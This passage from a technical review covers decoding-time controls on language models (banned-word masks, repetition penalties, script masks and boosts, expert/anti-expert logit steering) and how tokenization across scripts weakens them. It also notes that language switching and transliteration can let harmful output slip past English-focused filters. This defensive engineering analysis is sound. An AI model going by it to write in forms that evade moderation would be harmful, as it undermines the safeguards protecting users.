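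One card forbade the phrase *per la miseria*, an exclamation that contains the common words *per* ("for") and *la* ("the"). The program masked 2,171 tokens for this card, including *larghezza* ("width") and the English word "permitting". The same rule would be more disruptive in a language that the tokenizer splits into single letters. A single-letter token counts as the beginning of every stem that starts with that letter, so the program would mask letters needed throughout the language.

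### Bytes that a whole script shares

Masking a byte token can have even wider effects, because characters from the same script share their leading UTF-8 bytes. These are the values for the main Unicode block of seven scripts:

| Script | First byte | Second byte |
|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | E0 | A4 or A5 |
| Bengali | E0 | A6 or A7 |
| Thai | E0 | B8 or B9 |
| Lao | E0 | BA or BB |
| Burmese | E1 | 80, 81 or 82 |
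| Ethiopic (Amharic) | E1 | 88 to 8D |
| Khmer | E1 | 9E or 9F |

If a tokenizer splits Hindi into single bytes, every Hindi word starts with the byte E0. Banning one Hindi word by masking its first token therefore blocks all Devanagari text, as well as any Bengali, Thai or Lao text tokenized the same way. Developers sometimes block a script on purpose, for example to stop a model from switching languages, but here one entry in a list of banned words would block several scripts by accident.

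Masking the last byte avoids this but can produce misspellings. The last letter of विद्यालय is य, encoded as the bytes E0 A4 AF. The model has already produced E0 and A4 when the ban takes effect, so the mask removes only AF. The model can then generate a different final byte, which turns य into another letter, or leave the letter unfinished, which produces invalid text.

Current tokenizers rarely split Hindi this finely. Chinese is also fairly safe with Qwen3.8, which encodes 99.4% of Chinese characters without byte tokens (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026, *One Byte, One Token*). The risk is greatest for Amharic, Khmer, Lao and Burmese, where, with the MiniMax and MiniCPM tokenizers, byte tokens make up more than half of the text.

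### Chinese spam phrases with their own tokens

A non-Latin script doesn't always make a ban difficult, because some unwanted Chinese phrases were so frequent in tokenizers' training corpora that they have tokens of their own. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked six experts to examine GPT-4o's vocabulary, which GPT-5 also uses. The experts labelled 773 (46.6%) of the Chinese tokens with more than two characters as polluted, classing 459 of them as online gambling and 219 as adult content. The others included phrases such as "watch online", which are typical of spam but harmless in themselves.

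One of these tokens is 天天中彩票, roughly "win the lottery every day". A developer could ban the phrase in its usual form by masking one token, without affecting other words. This is useful for a phrase like 毛片 ("pornographic film"), which consists of the ordinary characters 毛 ("wool") and 片 ("film"). If a vocabulary had only the separate characters, masking 毛 would also block innocent text.

The number of polluted tokens differs greatly between vocabularies. Zhang and colleagues used a fine-tuned model to label the tokens and found none in GPT-4's vocabulary, 17 in DeepSeek-V3's and 48 in Qwen3's. A ban list can therefore cause side effects with one model but not another, even in the same language.

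A model may not understand a phrase even when the phrase has its own token. GPT-4o correctly explained 88.0% of normal Chinese tokens but only 43.7% of the polluted ones, and it could repeat only 54.2% of the polluted ones exactly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these phrases were common in the first stage of training but absent from later stages. Telling the model to avoid such a phrase may therefore be less reliable than masking its token, although they did not test this.

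### Frequency, presence and repetition penalties

Penalties discourage a model from repeating itself by lowering the logits of tokens that have already appeared. If token i has appeared nᵢ times, its new logit is

z′ᵢ = zᵢ − f · nᵢ − p · [nᵢ > 0]

where f is the frequency penalty and p is the presence penalty. The term in square brackets is 1 if the token has appeared and 0 if it hasn't. These are the penalties in OpenAI's programming interface, whose sampling settings vLLM largely follows.

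A repetition penalty divides a positive logit by a number such as 1.2 and multiplies a negative logit by the same number. It applies at most once per token, however often the token has appeared.

All three penalties are based on the assumption that a repeated token means the text is repeating itself. That is reasonable for an uncommon English word, but not for a byte. After 20 Devanagari characters spelled in bytes, the byte E0 has appeared 20 times, and a frequency penalty of 0.5 has lowered its logit by 10. If no competing token carries a penalty, this divides its odds by about 22,000, so a probability of 99.9% falls to about 4%. The five-word Hindi sentence about the school contains 22 such characters, so the penalty would reach this level before the sentence ended. In English, even "the" usually takes several hundred words to appear 20 times.

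Tokens that hold a whole letter build up a penalty more slowly. In the same Hindi sentence, the letters य and ह and the vowel sign ा each appear twice, so if they are separate tokens, the penalty lowers each one's logit by 1.

In vLLM, the repetition penalty counts the prompt as well as the generated text, while the presence and frequency penalties count only the generated text. A question in Khmer could therefore lower the logits of most of the bytes needed for a Khmer answer before the model has written anything. Most English tokens would be unaffected, which would favour a switch to English.

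A stricter control bans repeated n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. Hugging Face warns that a ban on repeated pairs could allow the name "New York" only once in an article about the city. With byte tokens, the same setting would allow the pair E0 A4 only once, so the model could write only one basic Devanagari consonant. A ban on repeated triples would prevent the model from using any letter twice, so it could not finish the word विद्यालय, which contains य twice. By default, the ban also counts n-grams in the prompt.

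Penalties can fail in English too, if the output is long enough. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-14B, on mathematics and science questions. The models wrote thousands of tokens per answer, and even a small frequency penalty eventually suppressed common, necessary tokens. In one example, the model repeated a token until the penalty became too high, then started repeating another. The repetition penalty worked better, but up to about 4% of answers still got stuck in loops when sampling had little randomness.

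Ginart and colleagues propose an alternative penalty that looks for repeated sequences. It borrows a file-compression method that saves space by replacing a repeated sequence with a reference to its earlier occurrence. The penalty lowers the relative score of tokens that would make the text easier to compress in this way. It becomes stronger as the repeated sequence gets longer and weaker as the earlier occurrence gets further away. In the experiments, it almost eliminated loops without reducing accuracy and slowed generation by at most 0.55%.

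This method still measures length in tokens. It searches the previous 512 tokens, which is about 400 words of English but only about 170 characters of Khmer when each byte is a token. Repeating विद्यालय would repeat 24 byte tokens, while repeating " school" repeats one token. Settings that worked in English might therefore penalize ordinary words in other scripts.

### A 27-billion-parameter model that writes only bytes

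Zhang and colleagues built a model in which every language has this problem. They reduced the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384 and continued training. The new vocabulary consists of the 256 possible bytes and some special tokens, so every UTF-8 byte is one token. The model kept most of its ability in mathematics and programming, but it produced Chinese text at about a quarter of the original speed.

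The continued training used only Chinese and English. In a small test of 22 languages, the byte model copied a sentence correctly in all of them, but without a reasoning step it answered a simple question correctly in only 13. The original model answered correctly in all 22. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to missing training data, because the byte model could still read and write the bytes in the copying test.

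Repetition became a serious problem for the byte model. A repeated sequence of eight units appeared in 46% of its answers, compared with 6% of a commercial model's answers to the same questions. Frequency and presence penalties had no effect. Zhang and colleagues explain that all common bytes appear within a few steps, so the penalties lower all their logits together. Lowering every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

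This explanation fits the presence penalty better than the frequency penalty. Some bytes appear much more often than others, so a frequency penalty should still change their relative probabilities. The paper gives no measurements for either penalty. In a mixed vocabulary, bytes compete with whole words that carry no penalty, so the penalty could instead push the model away from the script that requires the bytes.

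An early version of the software banned repetition byte by byte. In tests on pilot models, the ban was active on 41% of steps, because English, code and mathematical notation often repeat bytes within a span of 16. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the ban raised the score from 48.0% to 60.6% when the model reasoned before answering, but lowered it from 60.6% to 53.0% when the model answered without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues replaced the ban with a rule that ends the reasoning or the answer only after 1,024 consecutive steps of repetition.

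Training a version of the model to prefer its own non-repetitive answers reduced the share of defective answers from 11.9% to 7.7%, but accuracy on 300 school mathematics problems dropped from 97.7% to 80.7%. An extra training step on short, correct answers raised accuracy to 92.7%. Later training reduced defective answers to 0.2%, mostly because the model had nearly stopped reasoning before it answered.

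### Going back over whole phrases

A program can avoid many of these side effects by letting the model finish a word before deciding whether to block it. Paech and colleagues built a sampler that searches the output for banned words and phrases after every token. When it finds one, it goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability at that position, and samples again. The new probability is

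p′ = p · 10^(−10s)

where s is a strength between 0 and 1. At intermediate strengths, a phrase can still appear if the model has no good alternative, for example when a user asks for an essay about a banned word.

In the worked example, this method would remove the banned word and leave other text starting with "a" at its original probability of 0.08, compared with 0.082 under a perfect ban. The sampler searches text instead of comparing tokens, so the tokenization of the banned phrase no longer affects detection.

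Paech and colleagues tested the sampler on overused phrases in English stories written by Google's Gemma 3 12B. With lists of 2,000 to 8,000 phrases, the sampler removed every banned phrase and slightly improved the writing, as judged by another model. Banning the first token of each phrase instead reduced the quality score to 28 out of 100 with the longest list. If "catatonic" is split into "cat" and "atonic", such a ban blocks every word that starts with "cat". The experiment therefore didn't compare the sampler with the last-token bans in vLLM.

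Backtracking reduced speed by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list, because the program throws away text and generates it again. To avoid this slowdown, Paech and colleagues also trained models to prefer alternatives to the first token of each banned phrase. The trained models produced 83% to 92% fewer banned phrases, and their writing quality stayed within 1% of the original.

Candussio and colleagues compared backtracking with their stem-based mask in the Taboo experiment. Their program waited until the model had finished a word, reduced it to its stem, and compared it with the forbidden stems. If they matched, the program went back and blocked the word's first token at that position only. The table shows how many descriptions followed the rules of the game:

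| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of forbidden words | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.2% | 97.4% |
| Mask on all related tokens | 98.5% | 92.3% |
| Backtracking over whole words | 96.4% | 87.1% |

With Gemma, both token-level methods eliminated the forbidden words. The remaining failures were descriptions that named the target word, which neither method blocked. Such descriptions also account for most of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With Gemma, backtracking therefore achieved similar results to the stem-based mask without blocking hundreds of tokens in advance.

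Token-level constraints caused the model to switch out of Italian in about 6% of its descriptions, while an instruction alone did not. If this happened with a safety control, a ban list written in the original language might not cover the new text.

Backtracking still depends on how the banned word is tokenized, because both programs return to the word's first token and make it less likely or impossible. If that token is the byte E1, blocking it prevents the model from starting the replacement with any Khmer letter spelled in bytes. The restriction applies at only one position, but that may be enough to push the model into another script. Training against first tokens could cause broader damage, because the model would learn to avoid a byte that many harmless words need.

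The Taboo program also has to recognize where a word ends and find its stem. Spaces make word endings easy to find in Italian, but Thai and Khmer don't put spaces between words, so the program would need a separate tool to divide the text. The sampler for overused phrases avoids this step by searching for strings, but it can match part of a longer, harmless word.

None of these studies tested the same ban list in several scripts. Candussio and colleagues note that their results may not apply to languages with different word structures. The effects described here for Hindi, Thai and Khmer follow from how the software and tokenizers work, but no one has measured how often they occur in practice.

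## Masks and boosts for whole scripts

A script control acts on thousands of tokens at once, whereas a word ban blocks one string at a time. A program sorts the vocabulary by writing system, then masks some groups or raises the logits of others. Developers use script controls mainly against language confusion, in which a model answers in a language the user didn't ask for or mixes other languages into its answer. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) gives the example of a model that falls back on English.

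### Why the wrong language is a safety problem

A warning or refusal doesn't work if the user can't read it. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which government AI institutes gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, safety prompts in ten languages. One model answered 50% of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin. One model answered 35% of the Farsi prompts in English. Neither model officially supports Cantonese, and both date from 2024.

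One stray sentence can also change the language of an answer. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) put a Hindi sentence before each of 500 English trivia questions. The sentence told the model to ignore it, but Llama 3.1 8B still used Devanagari in 58% of its answers. Llama 3.2 3B, which has the same tokenizer, did so in 1.2%, so the tokenizer alone can't explain the switch.

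The automatic scorer marked about three quarters of the Devanagari answers wrong, including many correct ones, such as "Colombia" spelled in Devanagari. A safety filter that looks for English words could likewise miss a harmful answer written in Devanagari. Filters trained on many languages also have gaps. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites evaluations in which existing filters handled multilingual toxic text poorly.

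But keeping a model in a particular language doesn't make its answers safer. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave models a harmful English request and a web page translated into another language. When the instructions required an answer in the page's language instead of English, the share of harmful answers from four closed models rose from 50.3% to 57.4%, mainly because of increases in Chinese and Hindi.

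A model can also give a harmless answer without refusing. Nawal and colleagues checked harmless answers from four smaller models that had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, and only 40.0% were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model blamed language difficulties or wrote something unusable. These experiments used instructions rather than script controls, and tests of the script controls described below measured language and task quality but not harmful output, so the effect of a script control on refusals is unknown.

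### A fixed mask over 13 clusters

Unicode assigns characters to scripts, so a program can decode each token once and record which script it belongs to. Kwon and Park (2026) do this in *CHERRY* for a Korean model with 1.8 billion parameters. Its tokenizer adds 9,783 Korean tokens to a base vocabulary like that of cl100k_base. That base vocabulary contains 2,015 tokens written entirely in scripts that a Korean answer rarely needs, including 839 in Chinese characters and 729 in Cyrillic.

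The program sorts the whole vocabulary into 13 clusters. Each request can list the clusters it permits, and the program masks the rest before sampling, except for five that it never masks: code and symbols, digits, whitespace, control tokens, and neutral tokens that mix scripts. The request has to specify in advance which scripts the answer will need.

Kwon and Park tested the mask on only four prompts, with up to 128 new tokens each. Two were meant to elicit Chinese, but the model wrote no Chinese characters even without the mask, so these two provide no evidence of its effect. In the third, the program allowed only Latin script after a Korean prompt, and the number of Korean characters fell from 46 to 9. The fourth was a request for Python code, which remained intact. The mask added 11.2 microseconds per token, less than 0.25% of the generation time. Kwon and Park did not measure its effect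 on the quality of answers.

### A gate that chooses at every step

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, let a small neural network decide which scripts the next token may use. They sort the vocabulary into four families:

| Family | Contents | Tokens in Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese/Japanese | Any token with a Chinese or Japanese character | 27,658 |
| Latin | Latin letters, with or without symbols | 94,666 |
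| Symbols | Digits, punctuation and unidentifiable pieces | 10,355 |
| Low-resource | Every other script | 19,257 |

The last family includes Russian, Arabic, Korean, Hindi and Thai, although several of these languages have plenty of training data.

The gate takes the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers the model uses to compute its logits, as input and selects which families to allow. Suppose a model is translating into Thai and its most likely next token is Chinese. If the gate allows only the low-resource family, the program masks Chinese and Latin tokens and samples from the rest.

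This works only if the model also has a good Thai token available. Zhang and colleagues examined the points at which Qwen3-8B might switch language. The most likely token was in the wrong language 57% of the time, so always choosing it would not have prevented the errors. But a token in the right language was among the three most likely 99% of the time.

The gate learns from the model's own predictions. A token's logit is

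zᵢ = ‖h‖ · ‖eᵢ‖ · cos(h, eᵢ)

where h is the hidden state and eᵢ is the token's output embedding. A token with a long embedding can therefore get a high logit even if its direction fits the context less well. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have embeddings among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 0.14% of low-resource tokens. To correct for this, the training program divides each logit by the length of the token's embedding, selects the likeliest tokens, and teaches the gate to allow the families they belong to. The training data consisted of about 78,000 samples in more than 200 languages, and the language model itself did not change.

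Three rules limit the gate:

- It never masks symbols or low-resource tokens.
- It always allows the family of the previous token, ignoring symbols.
- It does nothing if the model's likeliest candidates include no token from an allowed family.

The second rule keeps text coherent, but it also means that after one wrong Chinese token, the gate will allow another.

The main test used translations from English into Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, limited to sentences whose reference translation had no Latin letters. The table shows the percentage of outputs with at least one wrong character, and BLEU, a score for overlap with the reference translation:

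| Model | Chinese/Japanese characters | Latin letters | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0 → 0.0 | 4.4 → 0.4 | 13.2 → 13.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 → 0.1 | 12.1 → 2.0 | 12.1 → 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 → 0.4 | 8.4 → 2.9 | 11.3 → 12.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2 → 0.1 | 1.0 → 0.5 | 16.9 → 17.1 |

For Qwen3-8B, explaining language confusion in the prompt reduced Chinese and Japanese errors only from 4.5% to 4.2%, and always choosing the most likely token had the same effect. On a knowledge test in Arabic, Hebrew, Greek, Russian and Vietnamese, the gate changed each model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

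The gate also removes some Latin text that belongs in the answer. On sentences whose reference translation contained Latin letters, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with such letters fell from 46.3% to 25.9%, compared with 38.4% for the references. The gate allowed 86.7% of the English insertions that human annotators had judged natural.

### A constant or adaptive boost

In *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026) favour the desired language instead of masking the others. The favoured set contains every token whose characters are all in the Unicode set for that language, plus numbers, special characters and the end-of-text token. The program adds a constant α to the logits of these tokens. They set α = 5, which multiplies the odds of choosing a token from the set by e⁵, or about 148.

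The adaptive version acts only when the choice of language seems uncertain. It compares the probabilities of the most likely token inside the favoured set and the most likely token outside it. If they differ by less than 0.8, it adds 1,000 to the logits of the favoured tokens, which effectively masks all others.

Suppose the model can choose between just one Thai and one English token. The English token's probability changes as follows:

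| No boost | Constant boost | Adaptive boost |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 0% |
| 97% | 18% | 97% |
| 5% | 0.04% | 5% |

The second row could be a technical term for which the model assigns a high probability to English. Only the adaptive version leaves it unchanged. The third row shows a weakness of that version, which is that a small chance of an English token remains when the model assigns a much higher probability to Thai.

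Ukarapol and colleagues had Llama 3 8B summarize up to 1,000 news articles in each of eight languages. When the prompt didn't name a language, the model wrote over 90% of the summaries in the wrong language for every language except French. The table shows the percentage of summaries in the wrong language for stronger baselines and for the two boosts. The fine-tuned model is Suzume, a version of Llama 3 trained on multilingual conversations.

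| Language | Prompt naming the language | Fine-tuned model | Constant boost | Adaptive boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chinese | 9.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Japanese | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| French | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Korean | 27.3 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 11.5 |
| Thai | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hindi | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Arabic | 5.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

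Summary quality stayed about the same or improved slightly compared with the prompt that named the language. The constant boost had no measurable effect on speed, but the adaptive boost reduced it by about 27%.

The results were worse for Qwen3-4B, which never used the wrong language even without a boost. Its Hindi score on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a human-written summary, fell from 21.8 to 16.6 with the constant boost and to 18.4 with the adaptive one. In most other languages, the constant boost lowered the score by about one point or less.

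The boost preserves the relative probabilities of the favoured tokens, and Ukarapol and colleagues nevertheless conclude from this that it doesn't reduce quality. But it also makes every other token less likely, including tokens that a good answer needs. A model that already keeps to the right language gets no benefit from the boost to make up for this drawback.

### Training against the first wrong token

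Developers can also train the model to avoid the wrong language. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) find the first token in a model's answer that is in the wrong language. They take the 16 most likely tokens at that position and let the model continue each one for three tokens. Training then makes the candidates that lead to the wrong language less likely and the others more likely. The update doesn't directly use the rest of the answer, so the model should lose less of its general ability.

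Training four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese raised the average share of answers without a wrong-language word from 96.7% to 99.2%, while accuracy on other tasks fell only from 58.4% to 58.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers raised the share to 99.1% but reduced accuracy to 50.7%.

These figures don't count English as an error. When Choo and colleagues did count it, clean answers rose from 63.3% to 77.6% and accuracy fell from 58.2% to 56.2%. They think the models rely on English for some of their knowledge and reasoning, so suppressing it does more damage. Unlike a mask, the training requires access to the model's weights and took about 6 to 10 hours per model and language on eight H100 processors.

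### Tokens without a script

A token that holds only part of a character doesn't belong to any one script. CHERRY's program never masks such tokens, which is how the model could still write nine Korean characters when only Latin script was allowed. MiniMax's tokenizer splits Lao text mostly into byte tokens, so the same exemption would make a mask almost useless against Lao. Masking those tokens would block other scripts too.

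Zhang and colleagues classify some fragments by their first two bytes. The Chinese character 学 ("study") has the bytes E5 AD A6. Any character that starts with E5 AD falls in the range U+5B40 to U+5B7F, which contains only Chinese characters, so the program puts a token with those two bytes in the Chinese/Japanese family. The byte A6 alone could end a character in many scripts, so the program classes tokens like this as symbols and never masks them. This matters less if the gate has already blocked the start of the character.

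Token boosting has the opposite problem because an incomplete character doesn't match any language's Unicode set and so gets no boost. A letter spelled in bytes therefore becomes less likely relative to whole-letter tokens. This may have contributed to the drop in Hindi quality if Qwen3's tokenizer splits some Devanagari letters, but Ukarapol and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

TLPO avoids the difficulty by looking three tokens ahead. By then, even a four-byte character is complete, so the program can decode it and check its script.

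### Scripts that languages share

Script controls cannot separate languages that share a script, such as Spanish and English or Cantonese and Mandarin, so a mask would not have stopped one model from answering 42% of Cantonese prompts in Mandarin. Boosting Latin letters likewise favours English as much as French, so the low error rate in the French token-boosting results probably comes from the prompt.

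The gate also misses some errors because its families are broad. Choo and colleagues show a Korean answer from Llama 3.1 8B that contains Ukrainian words. Korean and Ukrainian both belong to the low-resource family, which the gate never masks. Zhang and colleagues justify this exemption by arguing that text in a high-resource language rarely drifts into a low-resource one, but this doesn't hold in the experiment by Marwah and colleagues, where the same Llama model answered English questions in Devanagari. The gate would have allowed all of those answers. CHERRY's mask could block both kinds of error, except for letters spelled in bytes.

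### Code, names and transliterated text

Digits and punctuation cause little trouble because all three designs exempt or favour them. Program code is harder because it uses Latin letters whatever the user's language. On Python problems posed in Arabic and Hebrew, the gate changed the first-attempt success rate by at most 1.1 percentage points. The constant boost would make Latin variable names less likely in a Thai answer, but the experiments on it included only summaries.

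Names and technical terms often stay in Latin letters even when the surrounding text is in another script. Choo and colleagues exempt capitalized words, units, function names and web addresses from their error detector. In a Thai summary, the adaptive boost kept the abbreviation UNODC (the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime) in Latin letters. When the constant boost was too strong, the model spelled English words in Thai letters.

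Transliterated text passes every script check because the controls check only characters. Some transliteration is normal, such as the Korean loanword 소셜미디어 ("social media"). But *OLA* (2026), a study of prompts that mix Korean and English, found awkward transliterations in place of ordinary Korean phrases. Kwon and Park acknowledge that their mask doesn't address transliterated text.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) lists transliteration among the ways a change of language can weaken a model's safeguards. An overly strong script control could produce transliterated text by accident. A filter that searches for English words in Latin letters would then miss content it would otherwise have caught.

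## Steering with a second model's logits

Word bans and script masks begin with a list of tokens. But a harmful sentence can consist entirely of ordinary words, which no list could block without damaging other text. Another family of controls instead uses small language models, trained on good and bad examples, to score every possible next token in context, and adds their scores to the main model's logits.

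### Experts and anti-experts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained two versions of GPT-2 on public comments. The expert learned from comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the anti-expert from comments that at least half of the annotators had. At each step, both of them read the same text as the base model, which does the actual writing. The program then computes

p = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

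where z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies each token's probability by (p⁺ / p⁻)^α and rescales the results.

Suppose the text so far is "My neighbour is", α is 2 and the vocabulary has only four tokens:

| Token | Base logit | Expert logit | Anti-expert logit | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
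|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| late | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| tall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| stupid | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

The anti-expert gives " stupid" a logit one point higher than the expert does, so the token's logit falls by two. The logits of " late" and " tall" don't change, so they become less likely only because " kind" gains so much.

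In an example from Liu and colleagues, a woman has rejected a man's advance and the text continues with "he grabbed". The anti-expert gives "her" a higher probability than "his" as the next word. A word ban couldn't use this signal, because "her" is harmless almost everywhere else.

They tested the method on 10,000 harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Perspective API, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, rated each continuation from 0 to 1 for toxicity. The highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts, fell from 0.527 to 0.314. The share of prompts with at least one score of 0.5 or more fell from 52.0% to 12.8%. The text became somewhat less fluent. Experts trained on only about 650 comments each still reduced toxicity substantially.

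The same arithmetic can transfer other kinds of training. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) uses a small Llama 2 chat model as the expert and its untuned version as the anti-expert, and applies the difference between their logits to a larger Llama 2 model.

Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *Goodtriever*, replaced the two small models with two searchable collections of comments, one toxic and one non-toxic. For every position in a comment, the collection stores a vector that represents the preceding text, together with the token that came next. During generation, the program finds the stored contexts nearest to the current one and turns their next tokens into probabilities. A token w gets a probability proportional to

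Σ exp(−d / T)

where the sum runs over the neighbours followed by w, d is a neighbour's distance and T controls how much distance matters. The results take the place of the expert's and anti-expert's predictions in the formula above. On English prompts, Goodtriever reduced GPT-2's average maximum toxicity from 0.39 to 0.22, close to the 0.21 that DExperts reached, and took 43% less time.

### A test in nine languages

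Researchers had tested both methods only in English until Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *From One to Many*, applied them to mGPT, an open model from 2022 that covers 61 languages. Most of their experiments used the 1.3-billion-parameter version. They tested nine languages in five scripts: English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish in Latin script, Russian in Cyrillic, Arabic in Arabic script, Hindi in Devanagari and Korean in Hangul. They classed Arabic, Hindi and Korean as mid-resource and the other six as high-resource.

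The researchers took 600 English prompts about people from various social groups and translated them with Google Translate. They sampled 25 continuations of each prompt from the model and scored them with Perspective. The results below are percentage reductions in average maximum toxicity compared with the unsteered model in the same language.

For the high-resource languages, the team first used comments that people had written in each language. DExperts reduced toxicity by 28%, from 0.37 to 0.27, and Goodtriever by 38%, to 0.23. DExperts worked best in Russian (44%) and Goodtriever in Spanish (55%). Both worked worst in Portuguese (16% for DExperts and 23% for Goodtriever). Russian was the only one of these languages not written in Latin script, so a different script didn't by itself make steering weaker.

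No comparable collections of comments existed for the other three languages, so the team translated 3,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic English comments with an open translation model. The table shows the percentage reductions with each kind of training text:

| Training text | Languages | DExperts | Goodtriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | Six high-resource | 28 | 38 |
| Translated comments | Six high-resource | 32 | 44 |
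| Translated comments | English, Portuguese, Russian | 36 | 43 |
| Translated comments | Arabic, Hindi, Korean | 12 | 31 |

The last two rows come from one experiment, in which the experts and collections covered all six of those languages together. Steering was weaker for Arabic, Hindi and Korean with both methods, and the gap was much larger with DExperts.

Goodtriever reduced toxicity about as much when the base model was larger. Toxicity fell from 0.46 to 0.30 with a 13-billion-parameter base model and from 0.44 to 0.28 with the smaller one.

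### Token counts explain little of the gap

The translated comments form a parallel corpus, so their token counts give each language's premium with mGPT's tokenizer:

| Language | Tokens in the non-toxic comments | Token premium |
|---|---|---|
| English | 382,000 | 1.00 |
| Russian | 369,000 | 0.97 |
| Portuguese | 372,000 | 0.97 |
| Arabic | 426,000 | 1.12 |
| Korean | 475,000 | 1.24 |
| Hindi | 1,020,000 | 2.67 |

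Of Arabic, Hindi and Korean, only Hindi takes far more tokens than English. DExperts reduced toxicity by an average of 12% across these three languages, compared with 36% for the high-resource group. Even if it had no effect in Hindi, the average reduction for Arabic and Korean would be 18%, half that of the high-resource group. Fragmentation in Hindi could therefore explain the whole gap only if steering had made the Hindi text more toxic.

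A second experiment points more clearly to the training data. Pozzobon and colleagues translated a different set of comments into each language instead of the same set into all of them. With the tokenizer unchanged, the reduction from DExperts in Arabic, Hindi and Korean rose from 12% to 43%, slightly more than the 38% in the high-resource languages. The researchers think fine-tuning lets the experts apply what they learn in one language to another, so they benefit from more varied examples. Goodtriever, which doesn't update any weights, worked better with the same comments in every language.

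The study was not designed to isolate the effect of tokenization. The languages also differed in how much of mGPT's pretraining text was in each, how well the translation model handled them and how Perspective scored them. Separating these causes would require at least two versions of the base model that differ only in their tokenizer. The study also left out Thai, Khmer, Burmese and Amharic, which many tokenizers split much more finely than Arabic or Korean. The researchers chose languages partly because Perspective supported them, and it supports none of these four.

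### Transfer to languages without training text

The researchers also added the high-resource languages one at a time, retraining the experts from scratch at each step. They then summed how much each new language reduced the toxicity scores of the other five. When English came first, this total was 0.28 for DExperts and 0.09 for Goodtriever. When French came first, it was 0.26 for DExperts and 0.19 for Goodtriever.

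These first steps test transfer, because the experts had seen no comments in the other five languages. The total reduction of 0.28 averages about 0.06 per language, from a starting level of 0.37. English comments alone therefore reduced toxicity in the other languages by roughly 15%, about half of what DExperts achieved with comments in every language.

Languages added later helped less consistently. Adding Portuguese second slightly worsened the other languages' scores with both methods. The order of languages changed the score for a given language by 0.10 on average with DExperts and by 0.03 with Goodtriever. Five of the six languages use Latin letters and all six are high-resource, so these figures don't show whether English experts would reduce toxicity in Hindi.

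### Scores that differ by language

Perspective scores equally toxic text differently in different languages. Pozzobon and colleagues translated 50 hateful English sentences into five languages and verified the Portuguese versions by hand. Of the 50 sentences, 34 scored higher in Portuguese than in English. One sentence scored 0.74 in English and 0.28 in Portuguese, while another scored 0.43 in English and 0.69 in Portuguese.

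The study therefore reports percentage reductions, which solve only part of the problem. If Perspective doubled every score in one language, the percentage reduction would stay the same. But if it added 0.20 to every score, a drop from 0.40 to 0.20 (50%) would appear as a drop from 0.60 to 0.40 (33%). Percentages also could not correct the distortion from a scorer that missed certain insults altogether.

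Perspective may also favour translated text. Part of its training data was translated from English, which the researchers suggest is the most likely reason steering seemed to work better with translated comments than with original ones. That result was unexpected because machine translation had lowered the scores of toxic English comments in every language except Portuguese.

Fragmentation probably affects the scores less directly. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) point out in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* that the newer version of Perspective uses a model without a fixed subword vocabulary. The length of the continuations could still matter. If the multilingual test kept the English tests' 20-token limit, a Hindi continuation would hold only about three eighths as much content as an English one, leaving less room for anything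 toxic. The unsteered Hindi text would have the same limit, so the effect on the percentages is hard to predict.

### When the first token is ambiguous

Logit steering plausibly works worse on split words. If a tokenizer splits Hindi into bytes, nearly every word starts with the same token, whether it is an insult or a greeting. The expert and the anti-expert would give that token similar logits, so the difference between them would have almost no effect. No one appears to have measured this, so the argument rests on the formula.

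The formula suggests that splitting a word mostly delays the correction. For a word with the tokens a, b and c, the ratios at the three steps multiply to the ratio for the whole word:

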